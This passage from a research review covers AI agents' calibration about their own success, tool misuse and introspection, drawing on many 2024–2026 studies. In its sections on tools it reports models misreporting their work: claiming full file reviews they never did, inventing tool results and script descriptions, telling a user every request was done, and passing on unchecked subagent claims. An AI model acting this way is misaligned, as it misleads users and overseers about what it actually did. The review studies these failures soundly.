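At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so it separated the two groups better and AUROC rose. But confidence on the failing tasks kept rising. Late in the work it was nearly as high as on the solved tasks, and AUROC fell below its starting value. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when the researchers asked them to reflect on the submitted repair. For the OpenAI models, AUROC mostly improved step by step, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning on. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after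 submission than at the first estimate.

Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better because they thought training a model to reason would also teach it to notice and correct its mistakes. Reasoning models may not have done better because such training usually rewards a correct final result, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

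In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents' confidence fell as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which made it underconfident by ten points. Confidence dropped in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. It fell by similar amounts on repairs that later succeeded and repairs that later failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes in the sample, that could be luck.

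The two studies therefore disagree about the direction in which confidence moves, and they differ in several ways that could explain it:

- In the first, the model doing the work rated itself in the middle of the job. In the second, a separate agent read the partial record, with a prompt that asked about signs of confusion.
- The first used Claude Sonnet models and easier tasks, the second Claude Opus 4.5 and harder ones.
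- When a model finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. Their later averages thus include many finished repairs, while Kaddour and colleagues' checkpoints contain only unfinished ones.

Whether the reviewer sees a finished repair may matter a good deal. Claude's average estimate of success rose from 17% when repairs were three-quarters done to 61% when the reviewer saw them finished, although the same number of repairs worked. The estimates seem to have risen because a finished repair looks better than an unfinished one. This remains a guess, because neither study changed the conditions that differed between them one at a time.

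In *Last Step Matters*, agents gave their confidence alongside each tool call, in their written reasoning before the call, or in response to a separate request after each step. Discrimination changed over the task in a similar way with all three methods, so the choice of method does not explain the pattern in this setting. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through the task to 65% at the end, but only 31% of attempts succeeded, so the agents were still overconfident by 34 points. The fall was much smaller than in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

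In both coding studies, Claude models' confidence separated successes from failures less well as the work went on, so a rise or fall in it would have been a poor signal for stopping a job.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An AUROC computed across many tasks can be high even when an agent can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. Suppose an agent tries an easy task and a hard one ten times each. It can get a high AUROC by assigning more confidence to the easy task, even if it assigns the same confidence to every attempt at the hard one.

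*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests two small agents built on the open model Qwen2.5 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Early in an attempt, both agents were good at telling easier chores from harder ones, with AUROCs of about 0.83. They were much worse at telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same chore, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.46.

Over all steps of an attempt, both agents scored about 0.65 on that second comparison. A rule based only on the number of steps taken so far did better, scoring 0.75 and 0.68, because longer attempts tend to fail.

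The good scores between tasks may reflect little more than general knowledge of difficulty, which a model can get from text. Whether a particular attempt is failing depends on the agent's own actions, and these small models were poor at detecting it. Larger models may be better. Neither coding study separated the ability to judge a task's difficulty from the ability to detect a failing attempt, so their AUROCs may overstate the models' self-knowledge.

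### More information or only lower numbers

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They told the reviewer to search for bugs and then estimate the chance of success, instead of asking it whether a repair was correct. In one example, the task was to make a book's identifier appear in search results on the website OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer followed the data further, found that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave 25% to the repair, which did fail.

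Across all tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23 because the agent took nearly twice as many steps.

The reviewer's calibration may have improved because it found real problems, in which case its confidence should have dropped mostly on bad repairs. Or the prompt may have lowered its confidence in every repair. Because most of the repairs failed, lowering every estimate by the same amount would also improve calibration, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between repairs.

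To find out which had happened, the researchers measured how far confidence dropped on repairs that passed and on repairs that failed:

| | Drop on repairs that passed | Drop on repairs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's estimates dropped almost equally for good and bad repairs, and its AUROC did not improve, so the prompt only lowered its estimates. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger for bad repairs and AUROC rose, which suggests that the search for bugs found real problems. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Calibration error could not show whether the prompt helped the models tell good repairs from bad ones, because in all three models it fell by about as much as the average estimate.

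Platt scaling, a standard way of correcting confidences, gives another check. It uses a record of predictions and outcomes to fit two numbers, a and b, which turn each stated probability p into a corrected one. In a common form, the stated probability is first converted to log-odds:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The number b moves all the estimates up or down, and a widens or narrows the gaps between them. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.92, for example, a stated 50% becomes 28%, 73% becomes 35% and 90% becomes 44%. As long as a is positive, the tasks stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

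When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's ordinary reviews, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT was prompted to search for bugs. They conclude that the prompt gave GPT no benefit beyond what recalibration could provide.

The calibration error of 0.01 should be treated with caution. They report the scaling in one sentence, without stating which tasks they fitted it to or whether they tested it on different ones. If they had fitted it to a random half of the 100 tasks and tested it on the rest, the success rates of the two halves would typically have differed by seven or eight percentage points by chance, and the calibration error would have been at least about that large. An error of 0.01 is more consistent with fitting and testing on the same tasks. It shows that GPT's average was easy to correct after the fact, but not how well the correction would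 work on new tasks. The conclusion about the prompt does not depend on this figure, because the equal drops and the flat AUROC already support it.

Even a perfect correction would be of limited use here, because with an AUROC of 0.58, most of GPT's corrected estimates would have to be fairly close to 35%, much like Agent A's 40% for every task. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports the same separation between calibration and ranking on Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Platt scaling changed AUROC by only about 0.3 standard errors but improved a proper score by about 43 standard errors. That improvement is a large gain for someone deciding whether a job is worth its cost, but recalibration doesn't help someone choose which of two repairs to trust.

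### Newer models

The models in the two coding studies were all available by early 2026, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. Some later results come from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's October 2026 study of running times, which also asked agents to score their own work. The agents rebuilt an existing program, and hidden tests then scored the result as a percentage. An agent's own score estimates quality rather than the probability of success, but it can also be too high.

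Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. Both often gave themselves about 80%, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each program. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that earned less than 50%. Opus 5 usually scored itself too low.

The gap for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is smaller than the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found for estimates made after the work, but the figures are not comparable because a partly working program earns partial credit and a partly working repair does not. The weak relation between estimate and score is more telling, because no uniform correction could fix it. Opus 5 is evidence that recent models are not always overconfident. It is harder to say whether it judged its own work better than Opus 4.8 did, because the older two models estimated their scores in the same turn as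 the work and the newer two did so in a separate turn.

### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five experiments on sports, awards, drawings and factual questions. In the first, 502 Americans and two chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, predicted the winners of American football games during the 2023–2024 season and then estimated how many they had got right.

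| | Games predicted correctly | Own estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

The people were slightly underconfident as a group, but individuals were often far off in one direction or the other. ChatGPT's errors were significantly smaller, which reflects a good estimate of how predictable football is rather than better self-knowledge. Its estimates barely changed from week to week (their standard deviation was 2.2 points, against 17 between people). With about 14 games a week, luck alone would shift a forecaster's score by roughly ten points on average, so ChatGPT did about as well as anyone could by giving one sensible figure every time.

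A game of identifying hand-drawn sketches was a better test of knowing one's own skill. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article about the same research, reports that Google's Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated it had got more than 14 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did.

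People and chatbots differed most clearly after the task. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and afterwards guess 16. The chatbots did not adjust in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident. Cash and colleagues suggest this may be because people judge their performance partly by how it felt, such as whether an answer came easily, while a chatbot probably has to rely on what it has learned about which kinds of question are hard. That knowledge would help it forecast its performance but do little to help it review its own attempt.

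These chatbots are old, and not all models fail this way. Several of the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested separated successes from failures better after reflecting on a finished repair. In another of their experiments, some models also became less overconfident after being told that they had failed. Barkan and colleagues add that chatbots in the experiments by Cash and colleagues ranked their answers by likely correctness about as well as people or better. People's advantage therefore seems to be more in noticing how an attempt went than in judging beforehand which questions are hard.

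Nobody has compared agents' forecasts of their own success with those of professional programmers on long programming jobs. Barkan and colleagues considered this too expensive, because the programmers would have to predict their success at many hours of repairs and then carry them out. Programmers might also be overconfident about these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the agents' error is specific to language models.

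## What agents get wrong about their tools

An agent that thinks a failed search has worked will overrate its chances of finishing the job. Agents can be wrong about whether a tool exists, whether they called it, whether its result is sound, and whether they needed it. They can usually check the first two by reading the prompt and the record of their calls, but the last two are harder to check that way.

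### Tools that do not exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 296 questions that each required a specific tool, such as what time it was in Park Forest Village, without giving them any tools. A model should admit that it cannot look up the time. A failing model might instead write a call to a function named get_current_time, make up its output and answer from that. In a second version, the prompt offered a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and a model failed if it used that tool or invented a better one.

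One study tested whether training a model to reason makes it make up more tools that don't exist. It used reinforcement learning on tool tasks to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The data, rewards and settings were the same, but one version had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
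| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the rise. However, the version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, so part of the rise may reflect how much the training changed the model. Their other experiments give reasoning a role of its own. Training on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also increased the failures. Switching on the reasoning mode of another model, Qwen3-8B, raised its failures with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. (With no tools they rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four questions.)

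Training made the model better at calling real tools but did not teach it to recognize when it had none. A decline in its ability to follow instructions does not fully explain this, since its score on a standard test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the inventions, but the model then did worse at its tasks.

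These are small models, and larger ones have improved a great deal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report published with the model, covers a similar failure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of prompts that called for a capability it lacked, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for its successor, Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a fake call and a fake result as if they had really queried a database, whereas Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. More capable models therefore don't necessarily invent more tools.

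### Calls that never happened

An agent can also have a real tool, not use it, and report a result anyway. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave models 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, together with tools for looking up the answers. Two small open models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on the questions that required one. Several of their answers nevertheless began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. The prompt had asked for answers in that form and included an example, so the models may have copied the form of an answer based on a tool without doing the work behind it. (For mistral-7b, the software that reads the model's calls may also have missed some.)

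The harness can also cause an agent to report results without having run any tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 older agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, this error occurred in 0% to 42.5% of runs. Much of it happened because a model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the harness then accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. A harness that stopped the model after each call and returned a real result would prevent many of these cases. The model is still at fault for writing the answer before seeing a result.

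The same error appears in recent models on longer jobs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, such as checking a billing service for security problems. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file, and they compared the agent's report with the record of its calls. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each.

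| | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

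A false report doesn't prove that the agent believed it. The agent could have checked the record of calls in front of it, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no claim about intent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case that suggests how such reports can arise. Claude Fable 5 was helping a researcher with a paper and gave accurate tables drawn from result files, but it wrongly described what one of the project's scripts did, with the same confidence. When the researcher challenged it, the model replied, "I made up what rebuild_paper1a_strong.py does", and said it had invented some statements to sound complete. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the researcher had already found the inconsistencies and a model under such pressure may just produce a plausible confession.

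Developers now measure false reports themselves, and their figures are more encouraging. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the system card for those models, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 also describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But in the file test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs, and Sonnet 5 in 48%. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that summarizes a short piece of coding honestly can evidently still misreport a long review.

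The cards also describe failures in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another online account of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, reports that Anthropic examined 886 of its own working sessions with Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the faults seen in coding work, and that Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on the claims of its subagents (helper agents that it directs) without verifying them. An agent that does this can make a false claim about work it never saw. Better self-knowledge would not fix a different fault described in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, in which the model more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

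### Results that deserve more or less trust

Even when a tool call goes through, the agent has to judge the result. Gurram tested this by changing one detail of an agent's first call after the agent had written it, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The agent then received a real result for the wrong city and could recover only by noticing the mismatch. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, they rose by 44.7 percentage points. The agents often failed to notice that a normal-looking result did not answer their question.

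In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how such trust affects confidence. They distinguish two kinds of tools. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information of uneven quality, while verification tools, such as a code interpreter, run a calculation and return a definite result. In a pilot study, they tested one model on factual questions, where the tool was search, and on mathematics problems, where it was code. The model answered first without tools, then with tools and a prompt explaining how to use them, and finally after reinforcement learning on tool use.

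The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. Lower confidence is better. Its accuracy on the full test is in brackets.

| | No tools | Tools by prompt | Tools after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
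| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search almost always returns something readable, and a page about the wrong person looks much like a page about the right one. A faulty program often crashes or prints an absurd number, which gives the model a reason to doubt its answer. But a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, which may be one reason the model's confidence in its wrong answers stayed near 0.87 even with code.

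Search nearly tripled accuracy on Natural Questions, so some increase in confidence was reasonable. A model that cannot distinguish its failed searches from its successful ones should become more confident in all of its answers. But the gain in accuracy cannot explain the whole contrast between search and code, because code also raised accuracy after reinforcement learning, while confidence in wrong answers fell.

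But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tools, because the researchers used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, and trained the model by a different method for each. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at about 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, had 3 billion parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Before the reinforcement learning it could barely use code, and access to an interpreter cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with search were less well calibrated than models without tools, so the search half of the result has wider support. They also trained search agents with a reward for accurate confidence.

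An agent can trust a tool too little as well. Many of Soni's questions were traps in which the tool returned a value unlike the one a model had probably memorised. In one example, the tool gives a share price of $247.83, but the model's training text suggests about $180. A model that calls the tool and then answers $180 has ignored the result. Such failures were most common in finance, where the median rate was 12.2% across 17 of the models, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that familiar figures such as share prices may compete more strongly with what the tool returns. (These rates come from an automatic rule that sometimes marks a faithful paraphrase as a failure.)

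Soni told the models to treat every tool result as true, so distrust was always a mistake. In Gurram's experiment, the agents needed to distrust a result that looked normal. An agent that always trusted its tools would pass the first test and fail the second. An agent needs to know how often a given tool is right and what its mistakes look like.

Agents also misread error messages. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights, share trading and other purposes, with more than 300 tools between them. In one task, GPT-5.1 had to like a contact's latest post. When it tried, the app returned a network error with a message to try again. GPT-5.1 told the user that it couldn't complete the action and stopped. In a successful run, the agent called a tool that speeds up the app's network connection, tried again and liked the post.

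Li, Yang and colleagues use the term "strategic defeatism" for an agent's habit of treating every error as final and giving up. Such an agent underestimates what it can still do, even if it was overconfident when it began. The habit was especially common in GPT-5.1, which made only 2.6 valid calls per task on average and completed 19.1% of the 47 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model, made 10.2 calls and completed 55.3%. Three human volunteers with the same tools and instructions made 10.1 calls and completed 93.6%. Giving up did have one advantage, since GPT-5.1 made about a third as many unwanted changes to the apps as Gemini did.

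### Whether the agent needed a tool

Asked to work out 30 × 40 ÷ 2, a language model can simply give the answer. An agent described by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, wrote that it needed code to make sure of its calculation, and ran a one-line program to get it. The researchers call this tool overuse and define its rate as

overuse rate = α × β

where α is the share of all questions the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool when it has one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B had an overuse rate of 66.2%. It could solve about 82% of the problems unaided, so it called a tool on roughly four in five of the problems it didn't need one for. Mistral-7B's rate was 30.3%, but this is lower partly because it could solve only about half the problems in the first place.

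A tool call that turns out to be unnecessary isn't always a bad decision, because a model that can't tell which sums it will get wrong has some reason to check them all. But making an average of 2.5 calls per problem raised Llama's accuracy only from 82.3% to 83.2%. On a harder mathematics test, access to tools slightly lowered the accuracy of both models.

Qian and colleagues reduced overuse by training models on worked solutions in which GPT-4o had marked whether each step needed a tool and explained why. Llama's overuse rate fell to 37.8% on the school problems but hardly changed on the harder ones (35.6% to 35.2%). The marks were the same for every model, so they contained information about what is generally difficult for language models rather than the limits of any one model. This is some evidence that text can improve an agent's choice of tools even when it contains no record of the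 agent's own attempts.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether agents fail to recognise that they need no tool, or recognise it and call one anyway. Their 1,076 tasks include some that require tools, some that a model can do alone, such as translation, and some that mix the two. An example of a mixed task is to name the capital of France and give today's weather there, for which only the weather needs a tool. The researchers first had each of 18 models list the tools it would need without using any, and then let it work freely. They scored both against the correct set of tools:

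score = number of tools in both sets ÷ number of tools in either set

An agent that calls a weather service and a search engine when it needs only the weather service scores 1/2. If a task needs no tools, an agent scores 1 if it calls none and 0 if it calls any. The table shows four models' results on the tasks that needed no tools.

| | Judged that it needed no tool | Called no tool | Solved the task |
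|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 29.2% | 23.0% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% | 96.2% |

With reasoning switched on, Claude was better at recognising that it needed no tool but more likely to call one anyway. Asking an agent about its tools is therefore a poor way to predict which ones it will use.

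The last column casts some doubt on the labels, though. GPT-5 called tools least often of these four models and also solved the fewest tasks, so some of the supposedly unnecessary calls may have helped. Li, Yue and colleagues assigned the labels by type of task, whereas Qian and colleagues first checked which problems a model could solve alone, which makes theirs the better test of whether an agent knows its own abilities. GPT-5 also helped create the tasks, and Li, Yue and colleagues warn that this may have biased its results.

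Agents also fail to call tools that they do need. Soni gives each answer to a question that requires a tool one of three error labels: the model skipped the tool, ignored its result, or added invented details to it. A fourth label, unnecessary use, applies to the 250 questions that needed no tool. Here are five of the 19 models in the main comparison:

| | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Used a tool unnecessarily |
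|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok 4.3 did best overall, making none of the three errors in 86.3% of its answers to questions that required a tool. Skipping the tool was the most common error for every model except the two Llamas. This category also includes refusals and incorrectly written calls, so a skip doesn't always mean that the model thought it didn't need the tool.

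The Llama models called tools on most questions that needed none, yet skipped about a fifth or more of the necessary calls. They seem to have responded to the presence of tools rather than to the question. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama, never called a tool unnecessarily, so size does not explain the Llama models' behavior. Soni attributes the difference to the model family and its training.

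When agents skip a call in longer jobs, it is often a check. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), lists invalid assumptions among the common sources of error when agents combine several tools. Li, Yang and colleagues found that agents often assume nothing is left over from earlier use. In one of their examples, a shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the items the user wants and pays without looking in the cart, so the user buys the banana as well.

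In a longer run, a missing check spoiled work that was otherwise mostly correct. The user asked Gemini 3 Flash to sell some shares, find a news article and book a flight to Warsaw. Gemini did the first two jobs correctly. For the flight, it looked up the saved passengers, found only a Carl Lee, and booked the seat in his name, but the user was Bobby Shaw. In a successful run, the agent looked up the user's name, added Shaw as a passenger and removed an unpaid booking for Lee that was already in the system. Gemini never looked at the existing bookings before it told the app to pay for all of them. It made 69 of the 74 required changes and told the user that it had completed every request.

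## Whether models know their abilities by looking inward

An agent can check a claim about its tool calls against the record of those calls. It has no such record for a job it hasn't started, but it might be able to consult its own internal states. People seem to do something like this when they notice hunger without watching their own behaviour, an example from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). Philosophers call this privileged access. If a language model had such access to its own abilities, it could know its limits without learning them from text or feedback.

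### A test for introspection

Introspection is self-knowledge that a model gets from its internal states, which an outside observer can't access. This suggests that a model introspects on a fact about itself only if it predicts that fact better than an equally capable observer with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) uses a similar definition and gives the example of a model that correctly says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If people had often told the model that its answers were wrong, anyone who read their comments could reach the same conclusion. Without such comments, the model might be introspecting.

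Comparing a model's predictions about its own abilities with an outside observer's is meant to rule out explanations other than introspection. A model may predict that it will have trouble with a long repair because most models do, but an observer who knows which tasks are generally hard would predict the same. A model may also have a record of its past results in the prompt, which an observer can read too. In both cases, the model's prediction may be accurate and useful without any introspection.

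A model can also draw conclusions about itself from its own writing. Researchers reported that a language model could identify its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that when later researchers asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. The model was judging by the style of the sentence, which any reader could see.

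### Models that predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They also asked whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

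At first they did about as well as a guesser who always gives the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that were not in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To provide an outside observer, they also trained models on the same number of examples of another model's behaviour:

| | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
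|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't simply come from one model being more capable. In a separate test, more data did not help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves: they work out internally what they would write, then identify the property they are asked about. This would explain why the method failed for longer outputs. The models could not predict the length of their response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's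 correctly 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this result, pointing out that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two were trained differently, which would make each a poor predictor of the other. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that study's own experiment found that a model's judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer.

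An agent's ability is harder to predict than a single short answer because it is a rate over many attempts. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict such rates, again for behaviour such as giving in to pushback. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated at 0.24 with what they did. When the researchers asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. A model's predictions about itself matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27), and the most advanced models showed no clear improvement. Asking a model about itself did make its answers more flattering. For instance, models predicted higher exam scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

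Blandfort and Pawar's suggested explanation is that a model computes a short answer in one pass through its network, so training can teach it to report something about that computation, but no single pass contains its success rate over many situations. If they are right, self-simulation could help a model predict its next word but not how often it will succeed in repairing a login service.

### Predicting which answers are right

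Knowing what answer it will give is also different from a model knowing whether that answer is right. A model could predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia without knowing that this is wrong.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the observer test to correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects. In one version the predictor received only the question, and in the other it also received the answer. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

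| | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, with answer | Qwen's success, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by Llama | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Predicted by Qwen | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Given only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's success about as well as Llama itself did. Qwen predicted its own success slightly better than Llama did, which might reflect a little self-knowledge or just a stronger model. When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen's lead was largest on Llama's answers, whereas self-knowledge would have made it larger on Qwen's own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

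They also report that Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are less informative than the AUROCs because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

Tests on smaller models and other model families showed no consistent advantage for self-prediction either. Without extra training, Gemma3-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B had 0.822 on the same answers.

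Records of past results helped much more. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of eight models, including its own, and it predicted its own outcomes with an AUROC of 0.867. When they trained it only on its own outcomes, the AUROC was 0.835. Some of the gain may come from having about eight times as many records. The predictor trained on all eight models also learned about individual models. In a version given only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had answered, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. But the predictor learned about each model from the models' records, which any observer could have used.

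Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested self-prediction more directly, with no special training. They asked 15 models three kinds of question:

- **Associations.** Each model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session it had to say which of several given words had been on its list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. The models said yes far too often, and since most of the words had not been on their lists, always saying no would have scored above 50%.
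- **Refusals.** Each model predicted whether it would answer a request, some of which were about crime or other dangerous topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Most models' errors were mainly cases in which they expected to refuse and then answered.
- **Difficulty.** Each model put four exam questions in order of how hard they would be for it. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, among questions with the same result, if it wrote more to answer it. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning models did no better than comparable models without reasoning (68.3% and 68.7%), though they answered more of the questions correctly.

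On average, the models did best at predicting refusals, somewhat worse at difficulty, and little better than guessing at associations. A model could predict some refusals and some difficulty just from knowing which requests AI models usually refuse and which questions are usually hard. Ezra and colleagues did not ask other models to make the same predictions, so even the better scores may not reflect introspection. They argue that language models do badly because the models cannot run themselves. An agent with the right tool could send the question to a copy of itself and look at the result, but it would then be learning from an attempt rather than by looking inward.

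### Reading success from a model's activations

A model's statements may not reflect everything in its internal states, so researchers also examine those states directly. As a language model reads a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that turns these numbers into a prediction.

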